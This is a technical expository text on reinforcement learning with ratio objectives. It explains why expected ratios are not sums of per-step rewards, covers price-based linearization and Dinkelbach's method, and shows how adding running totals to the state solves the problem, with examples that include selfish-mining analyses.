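Memorylessness means that putting $t$ in front of every continuation leaves their ranking unchanged. Two expected utilities that rank all lotteries alike can differ only by a positive factor, here $m(t)$, and a constant, here $r(t)$.

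Written out, the utility is $r_1 + m_1 r_2 + m_1 m_2 r_3 + \dots$. This is the usual discounted sum if every multiplier equals $\gamma$, and a plain sum if every multiplier is 1. The multipliers may also vary with the state and action or exceed 1, so the formula covers a much larger family of objectives than reinforcement learning normally uses.

The expected ratio is outside even this family. Let $L$ be "one success in two attempts, then stop" and let $M$ be "stop now". After a record of 0 out of 1, $L$ is better, and after 9 out of 10, $M$ is better. Memorylessness would require both preferences to agree with the preference between $L$ and $M$ when there is no earlier record. The ratio doesn't determine that preference, since a run with no attempts has no ratio, but no choice of preference could agree with both.

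In the formula, a history multiplies the advantage of $L$ over $M$ by the product of its multipliers. That product is positive, so it can change the size of the advantage but can't reverse it. Discounts that depend on the state therefore don't help. If we allowed negative multipliers, a negative product after 9 successes in 10 attempts would reverse the preference between $L$ and $M$, as required. But it would also reverse every other preference, including the preference for adding one sure success, which should stay the same because it improves both records, from 0 to 1/2 and from 0.9 to about 0.909.

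Allowing multipliers of zero doesn't help either. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) relaxes memorylessness to allow terminal events, after which nothing that happens makes any difference. In the example, the agent still has something to gain or lose after both histories, so neither contains a terminal event. The paper also considers rewards with several components in strict order of priority, such as safety before everything else. These rewards don't need the continuity axiom, but they still need memorylessness, so they can't reproduce a ratio.

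A plain sum requires more than memorylessness. The additivity axiom of Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh concerns two histories, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, that end in the same state, and any two other lotteries $P$ and $Q$. For every probability $p$,

$$p(\tau_1 \cdot L) + (1-p)P \succsim p(\tau_1 \cdot M) + (1-p)Q$$

must hold exactly when the same comparison holds with $\tau_2$ in place of $\tau_1$. Here $P$ and $Q$ serve as weights on a scale. They measure how large the advantage of $L$ over $M$ is, by finding what it can outweigh. Under memorylessness, the past can't change which continuation is better. Under additivity, it can't change by how much. With this axiom in place of memorylessness, every multiplier can be set to 1 and the utility is a sum of rewards.

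Memorylessness can hold where additivity fails. Suppose one job pays 2 but cuts all later pay to a tenth, while another pays 1 and leaves later pay unchanged. The worker then takes a second job, which pays 10 or 5 before any cut. Taking the higher-paying job both times yields $2 + 1 = 3$, while taking the lower-paying job both times yields $1 + 5 = 6$. This is consistent with memorylessness, since a second job that pays 10 is better than one that pays 5 whichever job came first. But it violates additivity, because under a sum, choosing the better option at each step always gives a higher total.

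The ratio violates additivity even on the original four runs, where no preference reverses, because the short continuation beats the long one by 1/2 after a success but by 1/4 after a failure. In an appendix, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also show that memorylessness and the segment-exchange test, stated for lotteries, can together replace additivity. The test requires an even chance of $xy$ or $x'y'$ to be exactly as good as an even chance of $xy'$ or $x'y$, a condition they found in a 1976 work by Meyer on preferences over time. The ratio fails this test, since these two lotteries were worth 0.625 and 0.5 in the earlier comparison of two policies.

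Bowling and colleagues reach the same place from a different axiom, temporal $\gamma$-indifference. For each transition $t$ there must be a number $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 such that, for all lotteries $A$ and $B$,

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A,$$

where $\sim$ means "is exactly as good as". When $\gamma(t) = 1$, the agent faces two futures with equal probability and does not mind which of them $t$ delays. For other values, the condition amounts to saying that putting $t$ first shrinks every difference in value by the same factor $\gamma(t)$.

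We can check this for a ratio. Let $t$ be a failed attempt, and put it in front of three short runs.

| Run | Ratio | Ratio after a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 success in 1 attempt | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 success in 3 attempts | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 0 successes in 1 attempt | 0 | 0 |

The gap between the top two rows shrinks from 2/3 to 1/4, a factor of 3/8. The gap between the top and bottom rows shrinks from 1 to 1/2, a factor of 1/2, so no single $\gamma(t)$ fits both.

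Bowling and colleagues prove that, given the four classical axioms, their condition with $\gamma(t) = 1$ is equivalent to additivity. They state that it is equivalent to memorylessness if $\gamma(t)$ may be any non-negative number. Their proof assumes $\gamma(t)$ is positive, and the zero case needs the relaxed version with terminal events. So a ratio fails in the same place under each of these axioms.

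A state can predict the future well and still lack information needed to score it. In the coin game, the state predicts the next toss as well as anything could, but the payoff depends on past tosses. This is a reason to question memorylessness, which Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend by arguing that a state with everything relevant to predicting the future should also have everything needed to compare futures. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that writing down a per-step reward forces a goal to obey all five axioms, and that we should ask whether this is appropriate.

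A violation can also be a reason to doubt the goal. Suppose two surgeons care only about their success rates, and each is asked to perform an operation on the same patient that has an even chance of working. The surgeon with nine successes in ten operations refuses, and the surgeon whose only operation failed accepts, although the patient's chances are the same with either. If that seems wrong, the success rate is a poor objective for surgeons. If the final ratio is what counts, as in the coin game, the reversal is correct and the reward has to accommodate it.

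Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways to specify an objective. One, which they call inner multi-objective, computes several returns for each run, applies a function to them, and then averages over runs. The expected ratio has this form, with totals as the returns and division as the function. The ratio of expected totals has the outer form, which averages the returns first and then applies the function. They suspect that the most expressive of the 17 are intractable in general, which is a reason to use the special structure of a ratio rather than treat it as an arbitrary function of the run.

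### Ratios that are sums after all

The proofs require that histories with different totals can lead to the same state, and that the rest of the run can still change the denominator. If either condition fails, there may be a per-step reward whose sum reproduces the ratio.

The simplest exception is a fixed denominator $D$, as with the agent that always faces 100 tasks, because the rewards $n/D$ then add up to the ratio. They also do so if $D$ varies between runs, as long as the state contains its final value from the start. Suppose an inspector learns each morning whether there are 20 or 50 items to check, and the state includes that number. A reward of 1/20 or 1/50 for each correct verdict then adds up to the day's success rate. This would fail if the inspector learned the number only at noon, because the rewards for the morning's verdicts would depend on a number that wasn't yet known.

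The other exception is a state that already determines $N$ and $D$. Suppose a delivery robot leaves each morning with 20 parcels and a full battery, and does not recharge until evening. If its state includes the parcels on board and the battery level, the state determines the deliveries made and the energy used. Two histories with different totals never lead to the same state, so neither the exchange test nor the reversal applies. The ratio so far is a function $\varphi(s)$ of the state (set to 0 at the start), and the per-step rewards $\varphi(s') - \varphi(s)$ sum to the final ratio.

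This matches a theorem of Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh about goals for which only the start and the end matter, such as chess and freestyle swimming. For these goals, utility is always a difference $\varphi(s') - \varphi(s)$ between the final state and the first. In gymnastics, by contrast, the judges score the whole performance. A ratio normally depends on the whole trajectory too, but only on the first and final states if the state includes the running totals that determine it.

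Skalse and Abate describe an extreme version, a tree-shaped process. Only one path leads to each state, so the state encodes the entire history, and a per-step reward can reproduce any function of the run. They consider this a poor remedy because writing down the reward requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and the same reward would lead to different behaviour in another environment. Abel and colleagues prove a similar result, that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that suits them all. For one finite environment, their linear-programming method either finds a reward that matches a given ordering of trajectories or shows that none exists.

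When the numerator is fixed, a sum of per-step rewards can rank individual runs correctly, but not methods whose outcomes are random. Suppose a machine must finish exactly one job, and its score is jobs per unit of energy, $1/D$, where $D$ is the total energy used. Penalizing each step by the energy it uses ranks runs correctly, because less energy always means a higher ratio. Now compare a method that always uses 2 units with one that uses 1 or 4 units with equal probability. The second uses more energy on average, 2.5 units, but its expected ratio is higher, 0.625 against 0.5. If the machine has already used 10 units, the steady method has the higher expected ratio, 0.083 against 0.081. Energy per job has a fixed denominator and is exactly a sum, but minimizing it is a different objective that favors the steady method in both cases.

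A weaker requirement is that the reward make the right policy optimal, however it ranks the others. Skalse and Abate note that such a reward exists for any deterministic memoryless policy, as do Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh. It can give +1 when the agent takes the policy's action and −1 otherwise, but its designer must already know the right policy. This approach also fails in the coin game, where a player with nine heads in ten should stop and a player with one head in ten should go on, although both are in the same state. For such cases, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest adding more information about the past to the state, and *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* develops a general way to do this.

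The long-run ratio is not a sum of per-step rewards either, because changing any single step leaves the limit unchanged. For the same reason, however, it has no preference reversals. A poor first hour does not affect the ratio for a run that never ends, but in a ten-hour run it still counts toward both totals at the end. *Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes for Efficiency* (2024) proves that such a ratio is prefix-independent, which means that deleting any finite opening stretch of a run does not change its value. The paper uses this and one other property to prove that some deterministic memoryless policy is optimal.

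## The ratio of expected totals needs a price, not a memory

An expected ratio is not a sum of per-step rewards because the right choice can depend on the agent's record so far. No per-step reward ranks policies by the ratio of expected totals, $\mathbb{E}[N]/\mathbb{E}[D]$, either, but the reason is different and the remedy is simpler. Each step's reward can be its contribution to $N$ minus a fixed price for each unit it adds to $D$. At the right price, the policy with the best ratio also has the highest expected total reward, so the agent doesn't need to remember its record.

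### Mixing policies can reverse their order

Suppose an agent starts each run by choosing one of three jobs. Job A is one attempt that always succeeds. Job B is five attempts, four of which succeed. Job C is one attempt that always fails.

| Policy | Expected successes | Expected attempts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 0.8 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A or C, with equal probability | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
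| B or C, with equal probability | 2 | 3 | 0.667 |

Job A has a higher ratio than job B, 1 against 0.8. But if the agent tosses a coin before each run and does C on tails, B is the better job for heads, with an overall ratio of 0.667 against 0.5 for A. This is because the failures from C make up half of all attempts when the other job is A, but only a sixth when it is B.

Expected reward never behaves like this. If $J$ is a policy's expected reward, then mixing A equally with C earns $\tfrac12 J(A) + \tfrac12 J(C)$, and mixing B equally with C earns $\tfrac12 J(B) + \tfrac12 J(C)$, so whichever of A and B is better alone is also better when mixed with C. This is the independence axiom of utility theory. The expected ratio satisfies it, since the two mixtures score 0.5 and 0.4, the same order as A and B. It fails only the additional axiom of memorylessness.

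The argument assumes only that each run receives a number and that we average those numbers. It therefore also applies to rewards that depend on the whole history, including those computed from running totals, so more memory can't turn this objective into an expected sum.

### When a weighted sum is enough

The reversal is easier to understand with state-action frequencies. Let $x(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that a policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ during a run. Then

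$$\mathbb{E}[N] = \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,n(s,a), \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,d(s,a),$$

where $n(s,a)$ and $d(s,a)$ are averages over the next state. The expected total of any other per-step reward has the same form, so it is a linear function of the frequencies. Mixing two policies averages their frequencies. A memoryless policy can reproduce the mixture by choosing $a$ in state $s$ with probability $x(s,a)/\sum_{a'} x(s,a')$, so nothing here depends on a coin that the agent has to remember.

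Each policy can be plotted as a point, with $\mathbb{E}[D]$ on the horizontal axis and $\mathbb{E}[N]$ on the vertical. The ratio is the slope of the line from the origin to the point, so policies with equal ratios lie on the same line through the origin. Policies with equal values of a weighted sum $w_1\mathbb{E}[N] + w_2\mathbb{E}[D]$ also lie on a line, but the lines for different values are parallel. The two sets of lines therefore can't match across a whole region of the plane.

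Skalse and Abate show that, for discounted returns, a reward not built from $n$ and $d$ can do no better than one that is. They consider any objective that depends on a policy only through $k$ expected returns $J_1, \dots, J_k$, each with its own per-step reward. If some reward on the same states and actions ranks all memoryless policies as the objective does, then so does a weighted sum of the $k$ original rewards. Such an objective therefore has a matching reward only if it is a strictly monotonic function of some $w_1J_1 + \dots + w_kJ_k$.

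In their proof, if two policies have the same $k$ returns, the objective ranks them equally, so the candidate reward must give both the same expected total. The frequencies of memoryless policies fill a region without gaps, so this fact extends from the policies to every point of the flat space around them. A linear function that is constant wherever $k$ other linear functions are constant is a weighted sum of those functions, up to a constant. Skalse and Abate compare the result to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, in which a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities if the group is indifferent whenever all its members are.

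The condition excludes most ways of combining several returns. Maximizing the lowest return has a matching reward only if the same return is lowest under every policy. Maximizing the number of thresholds met has no matching reward if some policies meet a threshold that others miss.

For a ratio with positive $\mathbb{E}[D]$, a weighted sum can rank the points correctly exactly when they all lie on one straight line. Along a line that misses the origin, the ratio either only rises or only falls, so a weighted sum can give the right order. (With a fixed denominator, the line is vertical.) If the points fill an area, the weighted sum would have to stay constant along two different lines through the origin, which forces both weights to be zero. A, B and their mixtures lie on one line, so a reward can rank them correctly. Job C caused the reversal because it is off that line.

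### A price that picks out the best policy

Ranking every policy is more than we need if the aim is to find the best one. Let $\lambda^*$ be the best attainable ratio, and suppose $\mathbb{E}[D]$ is positive under every policy. No policy has a ratio above $\lambda^*$, so multiplying by $\mathbb{E}[D]$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[N] - \lambda^*\,\mathbb{E}[D] \le 0,$$

with equality exactly when the policy's ratio is $\lambda^*$. The left side is the expected total of the per-step reward $n - \lambda^* d$, called the linearized reward. Its highest possible expected total is therefore zero, and the policies that reach zero are exactly those with the best ratio. That is the whole proof.

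We can interpret $\lambda^*$ as the price of one unit of the denominator, since that unit could have earned $\lambda^*$ elsewhere. *Optimal Nudging* (Uribe Muriel, Lozano and Anderson, 2015) gives the example of a game in which a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. A cautious player always wins, but takes 100 moves. A hasty player wins only 60% of games, for an average payoff of 0.2, but takes 10 moves on average. The hasty player therefore earns 0.02 per move and the cautious one 0.01. At a price of 0.02 per move, the hasty player breaks even, while the cautious player has a net loss of 1 because 100 moves cost 2.

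The linearized reward can still misorder suboptimal policies. A policy with ratio $\rho$ scores $(\rho - \lambda^*)\,\mathbb{E}[D]$, so when its ratio is below $\lambda^*$, a larger expected denominator lowers its score. At a price of $\lambda^* = 1$, jobs B and C both score −1, although their ratios are 0.8 and 0. This matters if training stops at a suboptimal policy. Skalse and Abate ask for a reward that orders all policies correctly because finding the optimal policy is often impossible in a complex environment.

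### Finding the price

The reward contains the best ratio, which we don't know until we have solved the problem. Dinkelbach's iteration starts with a guess at this ratio. It finds the best policy for that guess, uses that policy's ratio as the next guess, and repeats until the best expected total reward is zero.

| Price $\lambda$ | A scores $1-\lambda$ | B scores $4-5\lambda$ | C scores $-\lambda$ | Best policy | Its ratio |
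|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | B | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 | A | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | A | 1 |

At a price of 0, the denominator doesn't affect the total, so the agent chooses B for its four successes. At 0.8, B's total is zero and A's is positive, so the agent switches to A. At 1, the best total is zero, so the iteration stops with A.

Whenever the best total is positive, the chosen policy has $\mathbb{E}[N] > \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[D]$, so its ratio is higher than the current price $\lambda$. The price therefore rises in every round until the last. A finite decision process has finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so the iteration ends. This procedure is Newton's method applied to the best total as a function of $\lambda$. The function is convex and falls to zero at $\lambda^*$, and each new price is the point where its tangent at the current price crosses zero.

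Ma, Liu and Xia apply the same transform to the Sharpe ratio and prove that the successive ratios rise to the global optimum. Their case is harder because removing the division still leaves a variance in the objective. Each round therefore needs its own inner iteration, whereas any standard solver works for ordinary totals.

A linear program can find the best policy and the price together. The ratio doesn't change if we multiply all the frequencies by the same positive number, so we can choose the multiplier that makes the denominator equal to 1. Write $y(s,a) = t\,x(s,a)$ with $t = 1/\mathbb{E}[D]$, and let $\mu(s')$ be the probability that a run starts in $s'$. The program is

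$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximize}\quad & \sum_{s,a} y(s,a)\,n(s,a)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_a y(s',a) = t\,\mu(s') + \sum_{s,a} P(s'\mid s,a)\,y(s,a)\quad\text{for each non-final } s',\\
& \sum_{s,a} y(s,a)\,d(s,a) = 1,\qquad y \ge 0,\quad t \ge 0 .
\end{aligned}$$

The first constraint makes the agent leave each state as often as it enters it. The second replaces the division. This change of variables is the Charnes–Cooper transformation, and the optimal value of the program is $\lambda^*$. By linear programming duality, $\lambda^*$ is also the multiplier on the second constraint, so we don't need to supply it in advance. For the three jobs, the program allocates one expected attempt. Allocating it all to A gives 1 success, and allocating it all to B gives 0.8.

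Both methods require the transition probabilities. An agent that learns by trial and error can instead follow the gradient of the ratio. If $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters of the policy and $\rho$ for its current ratio, the quotient rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[N]}{\mathbb{E}[D]} = \frac{\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[N] - \rho\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[D]}{\mathbb{E}[D]} .$$

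The numerator is the ordinary policy gradient for the reward $n - \rho d$, with $\rho$ held fixed while we differentiate. Dividing by $\mathbb{E}[D]$ only changes the size of the step. Suppose the agent chooses A and B equally often, so its expected totals are 2.5 and 3 and their ratio is 0.833. With $\rho = 0.833$, A scores 0.167 and B scores −0.167, so the gradient shifts probability towards A. With the reward $n$ alone, it would shift probability towards B.

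In *Reinforcement Learning for Cost-Aware Markov Decision Processes*, Suttle, Zhang and colleagues (2021) developed two algorithms for optimizing the ratio of long-run average reward to long-run average cost. The first is a form of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state. They prove that it converges to the global optimum when it stores a separate entry for every state and action. The second adjusts a policy using a learned value estimate, and they prove that it converges when that estimate is a linear function of features. This second guarantee is weaker, because the policy it converges to may not be the best one.

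### Why the agent can forget its record

At a fixed price, maximizing the linearized reward is an ordinary decision problem. In a finite process whose runs always end, such a problem has a deterministic, memoryless policy that is optimal even among policies that use the history. The same policies maximize the ratio of expected totals, so the agent doesn't need running totals for that objective.

In the preference reversal from the previous section, the agent could stop or make two more attempts with one success. With a price of $\lambda$ per attempt, continuing adds $1 - 2\lambda$ to the total whether the record is 0 out of 1 or 9 out of 10, because the earlier attempts count equally in both options. The agent should therefore continue if the price is below one half and stop if it is above. In the coin game the price is one half, and every stopping rule with a finite expected number of tosses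 scores zero, which is correct because they all have the same ratio.

In *A Rigorous Risk-aware Linear Approach to Extended Markov Ratio Decision Processes*, Zadorojniy, Osogami and Davidovich show in another way why randomizing doesn't help. Their algorithm starts from the policy with the smallest expected denominator and changes the action in one state at a time, each time choosing the change that increases the numerator most per unit increase in the denominator. Between two successive policies, the numerator is a linear function of the denominator, so the ratio is highest at one of the two policies. A deterministic policy is therefore at least as good as any mixture between them.

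All of this requires every policy to have a positive expected denominator. If a policy could have $\mathbb{E}[N] = \mathbb{E}[D] = 0$, for example by doing nothing, it would score zero at every price and tie with the best policy at $\lambda^*$, although its ratio is undefined. If a policy had a positive expected numerator and a zero expected denominator, no finite price would bring its score down to zero. If the expected denominator could be negative, multiplying by it would reverse the inequality in the proof. Single steps, and even whole runs, may still have $D = 0$ as long as the average over runs is positive. This is a weaker requirement than that of the expected ratio, which needs a positive $D$ in every run.

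### The same price for a run that never ends

For the long-run ratio, let $x(s,a)$ be the fraction of steps on which the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. If every policy leads to a single set of states that the process keeps revisiting, this ratio equals $\sum x\,n / \sum x\,d$, and the same proof applies to the average reward per step.

In the production line from the first section, the aim is a low cost per item, so we subtract a price for each item made from the controller's costs to get a net cost. At a price of 2.379 per item, the net cost of one cycle is zero at medium speed, 1.26 at slow speed and 4.37 at fast speed. Medium speed is therefore optimal, and the controller does not need a count of the items made.

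von Essen and Jobstmann prove that a deterministic memoryless policy is optimal for the long-run ratio in every finite decision process. Besides prefix-independence, they use the fact that if we cut a run into pieces and sort them alternately into two new runs, the original is no better than the better of the two. The total of the original is the sum of the two totals, so its ratio lies between theirs, and an agent gains nothing by alternating between two ways of behaving.

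Their software solved the two-client server example, which has 24 states, in under a tenth of a second. The resulting server acknowledges 10 of every 12 requests. It favours the client that sends more requests when ignored, except when only the other client has a request outstanding. This rule requires the server to track which requests are outstanding, but not how many it has served.

One price may not be enough if the process can settle permanently in different regions. The delivery robot ends up in either a flat or a hilly district, and the best ratio differs between them, so each district needs its own price. If the robot could choose its district, we would first solve each district separately, then treat the choice between them as an ordinary decision problem where the reward for settling in a district is its best ratio.

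The result can also fail under extra requirements. Chen and colleagues require a robot to return to certain target states infinitely often. If visiting these states lowers efficiency, the robot does best by visiting them less and less often, which no policy with finite memory can do. Chen and colleagues instead use a memoryless policy that comes as close to the optimum as desired. At each step, it usually follows the most efficient policy, but with a small probability it follows a second policy that reaches every state.

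### From Derman's linear programs to blockchain mining

Decision problems with this kind of objective are called Markov ratio decision processes. According to Zadorojniy and colleagues, Cyrus Derman reduced the undiscounted version to a linear program in 1962, and Aggarwal and co-authors did the same for the discounted version in 1977. Derman required a strictly positive denominator at every step and started from a ratio of expected costs. Von Essen and Jobstmann start from the ratio of a single run and allow steps with a zero denominator. They solve the resulting program with a sequence of ordinary linear programs, a method they credit to a 1956 paper by Isbell and Marlow on attrition games.

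Under one extra assumption, the algorithm of Zadorojniy and colleagues is strongly polynomial, which means that the number of arithmetic steps grows with the number of states and actions but not with the number of digits in the rewards and probabilities. The assumption is that the actions can be ordered so that a later action always raises the expected denominator, whatever the agent does in other states. This is plausible when an investor chooses how much to invest and the denominator is risk.

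Much of the recent work on these problems comes from research on cryptocurrency security. Bitcoin miners compete to add blocks to a shared chain and earn a reward for each of their blocks that the network accepts. A miner can sometimes gain by keeping new blocks secret and publishing them later, so that other miners waste effort on blocks that the network discards. A miner who does this wants to maximize their share of accepted blocks, so $n$ counts that miner's accepted blocks and $d$ counts all accepted blocks.

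Sapirshtein, Sompolinsky and Zohar (2015), in *Optimal Selfish Mining Strategies in Bitcoin*, solved this with a price $\rho$. The reward is $1-\rho$ for each accepted block from the attacker and $-\rho$ for each accepted block from anyone else, which equals $n - \rho d$. They find the right price by repeatedly halving an interval. The price is too low if the best average reward is positive and too high if it is negative. Starting from the interval between 0 and 1, they need 20 halvings to reach their chosen precision, and they solve one decision problem for each.

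In one setting, an attacker with 35% of the computing power could collect 37.08% of the rewards, against 36.65% for the best-known earlier strategy and 35% for honest mining. The model's state records the lengths of the competing branches since they split and whether the network is divided between them. It doesn't record how many blocks the network accepted before the split, although the objective counts all of them.

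One can also solve a single problem instead of 20. Bar-Zur, Eyal and Tamar (2020), in *Efficient MDP Analysis for Selfish-Mining in Blockchains*, considered stopping each run when its denominator reaches a fixed total $H$, which would turn the ratio into a sum divided by $H$. But the state would then have to include the accumulated denominator, and they judged that this would add too many states. They instead end each run at random, with probability $1/H$ for each unit of the denominator. The expected denominator is then close to $H$ under every policy, and the state doesn't need to include the running total.

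This method has no explicit price, but the risk of ending the run has the same effect. Under a good policy, the agent collects about $\lambda^* H$ on average in the rest of the run. Each unit of the denominator ends the run with probability $1/H$, so the expected loss per unit is about $\lambda^*$.

Bar-Zur and colleagues prove that the error shrinks in proportion to $1/H$, provided the average denominator per step stays above some positive number under every policy. Their method needed about a tenth of the computation that repeated halving did, and the two agreed on the 35% attacker's revenue to five decimal places. *Automated Selfish Mining Analysis for DAG-Based PoW Consensus Protocols* (2025) applies the method with $H = 100$ to systems in which a block can have several predecessors. The random ending makes the result approximate, so the analysis then evaluates the policy in the original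 process, dividing its long-run average reward by its long-run average progress.

A series of priced problems is still useful when a guarantee matters more than speed. In *Fully Automated Selfish Mining Analysis in Efficient Proof Systems Blockchains*, Chatterjee, Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues (2024) study systems in which trying to extend a block takes little computation, so an attacker can work on many branches at once. They reduce the attacker's share to an average reward per step and obtain a strategy whose result is within any chosen distance of the optimum for their model. They contrast this with earlier work using deep reinforcement learning, which found strategies but could not bound how far these were from the optimum.

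### When the price is out of date

The price $\lambda^*$ depends on the environment as well as the objective, because it is the best ratio the environment allows. Suppose job A disappears and the agent gains option F, which makes no attempt half the time and one failed attempt otherwise. F's expected totals are 0 successes and 0.5 attempts.

| Policy | Ratio | Score at the old price, 1 | Score at the new price, 0.8 |
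|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.8 | −1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | −1 | −0.8 |
| F | 0 | −0.5 | −0.4 |

At the old price, the agent chooses F and never succeeds, although B would succeed in four attempts out of five. That price is now higher than any ratio the agent can reach, so every job makes a loss, and F loses least because it attempts so little. If the price is too low, the agent instead uses too much of the denominator, as it did when it chose B over A at price 0.

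Small errors in the price can be harmless. With the original three jobs, any price above 0.75 selects A. After the change, any price below about 0.89 selects B. More generally, if the agent maximizes reward at a price $\lambda$ and ends up with denominator $D_\lambda$, while the best policy has denominator $D_*$ (both expected totals), then its ratio falls short of the best by at most

$$(\lambda - \lambda^*)\left(\frac{D_*}{D_\lambda} - 1\right).$$

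A wrong price therefore lowers the ratio only slightly when all good policies have similar denominator totals. In the example, however, B makes ten times as many attempts as F, and an error of 0.2 in the price reduces the ratio from 0.8 to 0.

Dinkelbach's iteration corrects the price quickly. F has a ratio of 0, so the iteration starts at price 0, where the best policy is B. B has a ratio of 0.8, and at that price the best total is zero, so the iteration stops. But the agent has to measure both totals in the new environment and solve the problem again there. An agent that has stopped learning can't do this, so it keeps the policy it optimized for the old price.

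## Adding the running totals to the state

To maximize the expected ratio, $\mathbb{E}[N/D]$, an agent must keep track of its running totals, which it could ignore if it were maximizing the ratio of expected totals. The direct way to do this is to add the running values of $N$ and $D$ to the state, which makes the problem an ordinary decision process with a per-step reward.

### The augmented process

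Take a decision process with transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$ and per-step quantities $n$ and $d$. The new process has the same actions, but its state is $(s, N, D)$, the original state together with the running totals. Every run starts with both totals at zero. When the agent takes action $a$ in $(s,N,D)$ and the original process moves to $s'$, the totals become

$$N' = N + n(s,a,s'), \qquad D' = D + d(s,a,s').$$

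This arithmetic adds no randomness, so the new process inherits the old transition probabilities:

$$P^{+}\big((s',N',D')\mid (s,N,D),a\big)=\begin{cases}P(s'\mid s,a) & \text{if } N' \text{ and } D' \text{ are the updated totals,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For example, an agent with 9 successes in 10 attempts is in the state ("ready", 9, 10). If it makes another attempt with a 60% chance of success, it moves to ("passed", 10, 11) with probability 0.6 and to ("failed", 9, 11) with probability 0.4.

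The reward is zero at every step except the last, where it is $N'/D'$. This is a per-step reward in the new process, because the next state contains both numbers.

*Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* gives this construction for any function of a run's rewards. In the worst case the agent has to store every reward so far, so its memory grows with the length of the run. If the objective depends only on quantities that the agent can update one step at a time, such as sums, products or maxima, a fixed number of extra variables is enough, and a ratio needs two, one for the sum in the numerator and one for the sum in the denominator.

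If the agent is free to make no attempts, a run can end with $D = 0$, which leaves its ratio undefined. The designer then has to choose a reward $c$ for such a run, and this choice is part of the objective. Suppose an agent can either make one attempt, with a 70% chance of success, or make none. It will make the attempt if $c$ is below 0.7 and decline if $c$ is above 0.7.

Adding 1 to the denominator, the fix for unending runs, can change how finite runs rank. The table of example objectives in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* does this for the average reward, so a run with $T$ steps scores the sum of its rewards divided by $T+1$. This can change the ranking only if runs differ in length. For example, one success in one attempt has a higher true ratio than nine in ten (1 versus 0.9), but it now scores lower (1/2 versus 9/11, or about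 0.82).

### Why the two processes agree

The new process is useful only if each policy's total reward in it equals the policy's score in the original process. For a ratio objective, a short proof shows that the two are equal.

Let $\pi(a\mid s,N,D)$ be a policy for the new process. An agent can follow it in the original process by keeping a tally. Take any trajectory $s_0, a_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$ of the original process and write the running totals next to each state. This produces exactly one trajectory of the new process, and erasing the totals recovers the original. If $\mu(s_0)$ is the probability of starting in $s_0$, both trajectories have probability

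$$\mu(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\pi(a_t\mid s_t,N_t,D_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t),$$

because the totals update with certainty. They also have the same score, since the only nonzero reward in the new process is $N_T/D_T$, the ratio of the original run. Multiplying each score by its probability and adding over all trajectories gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_T\big] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\frac{N}{D}\right].$$

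The proof in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* also covers rewards that are random even when the transition is known. Several old trajectories can then correspond to the same new one, whose probability is the sum of theirs.

The equality holds for every policy, so the new process ranks all policies in the same order as the expected ratio does, but the linearized reward can put suboptimal policies in the wrong order.

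An agent can't do better by remembering more than its totals, such as the order of its successes, at least when every run ends within a fixed number of steps and the state shows when it ends. A policy that uses the whole history of the original process is also a history-based policy in the new one, because the history determines the totals. The new process has per-step rewards, so it has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, which is now $(s,N,D)$.

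*Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (Lepel and Barakat, 2024) proves a stronger result for a single total. For every history-based policy, there is a policy that uses only the state, the running total and the step number and gives the final total the same probability distribution. At each state, total and step, this policy chooses each action with the original policy's average probability over the histories that lead there. Any objective that depends only on the distribution of the final total therefore has the same value under both policies. The same argument works with two totals.

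We can now write the equation that dynamic programming solves, known as the Bellman equation. Let $V(s,N,D)$ be the highest expected final ratio that the agent can reach from $(s,N,D)$. Then

$$V(s,N,D)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V\big(s',\,N+n(s,a,s'),\,D+d(s,a,s')\big),$$

with $V(s,N,D)=N/D$ when $s$ is a final state. The usual term for the immediate reward is missing because the final value already includes the only payment.

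*On the Sn/n-Problem* (2019) writes the value of the coin game in a similar form,

$$V(t,x)=\sup_\tau \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{x+S_\tau}{t+\tau}\right],$$

where $t$ is the number of tosses so far, $x$ is the total so far, and $S_\tau$ is what the next $\tau$ tosses add to it. The player chooses the rule that determines $\tau$.

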